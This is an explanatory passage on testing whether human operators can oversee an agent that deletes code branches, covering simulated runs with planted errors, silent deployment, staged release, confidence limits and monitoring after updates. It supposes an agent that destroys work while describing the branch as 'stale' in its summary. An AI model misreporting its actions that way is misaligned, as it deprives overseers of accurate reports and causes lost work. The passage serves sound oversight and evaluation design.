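Suppose five operators will supervise the agent that cleans up branches. The team sets up a copy of the server that isn't connected to the real one. Each operator handles ten clean-up requests among other tasks. Four of the ten would destroy someone's work, and in two of those four the agent wrongly describes the branch as "stale" in its summary. The team replays each run with and without the operator's decision, then checks which branches survived and whether the clean-up was finished.

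This gives only 20 dangerous cases. If operators get 18 of them right, their true success rate could be from about 70% to 97%, even if the cases are independent. A simulation this small can expose a bad warning, but it can't show that a good one is reliable. Before going further, the team could let the agent propose deletions on the real server without carrying any out, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls silent deployment. This would show how often the agent selects the wrong branches in this company's code, but not how operators respond.

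In the next stage, the agent deletes real branches. The operator approves every deletion, and the harness tags each branch before deleting it so that anyone can restore it. About one prompt in 50 is a planted error. If each of the five operators answers 20 prompts a day, together they will review about 100 planted errors in ten weeks. The team should set the required catch rate before it sees the results, based on how much harm a lost branch would do and how much time a review takes. It should also time a few restorations, since a tag is of little use if nobody remembers how to restore a branch from it.

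If the results are good enough, the team can release the design on a few randomly chosen projects, where the agent deletes merged branches without asking but still needs approval to delete unmerged ones. The other projects keep the old arrangement for comparison. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) recommends widening what an agent may do only where evidence shows that people can detect its failures and recover from them. It also warns against treating a takeover button as proof of control.

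The release will not show that serious harm is rare. After 300 deletions without a loss, the loss rate could still be as high as 1%, and it took more than 100,000 women to record 175 interval cancers in MASAI. The team should therefore decide in advance what would stop the release early, such as one branch that nobody can restore. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early check in MASAI, an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women that found no decline in cancer detection.

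The team has to keep measuring after the release because the agent, the operators and the code all change. The National Academies call for user tests before any software update that affects how people interact with the system, since small changes can have unexpected effects. The operators should therefore repeat the hardest cases in the simulation before the branch agent gets a new model or a reworded prompt. The team can keep planting errors at the same rate, about 40 a month. With so few, a fall from 32 catches to 28 could easily be chance, so the team should look at several months together before it blames the operators or the update. It also needs to give everyone who uses the server an easy way to report a missing branch, or the records will contain only the losses that the operators noticed.
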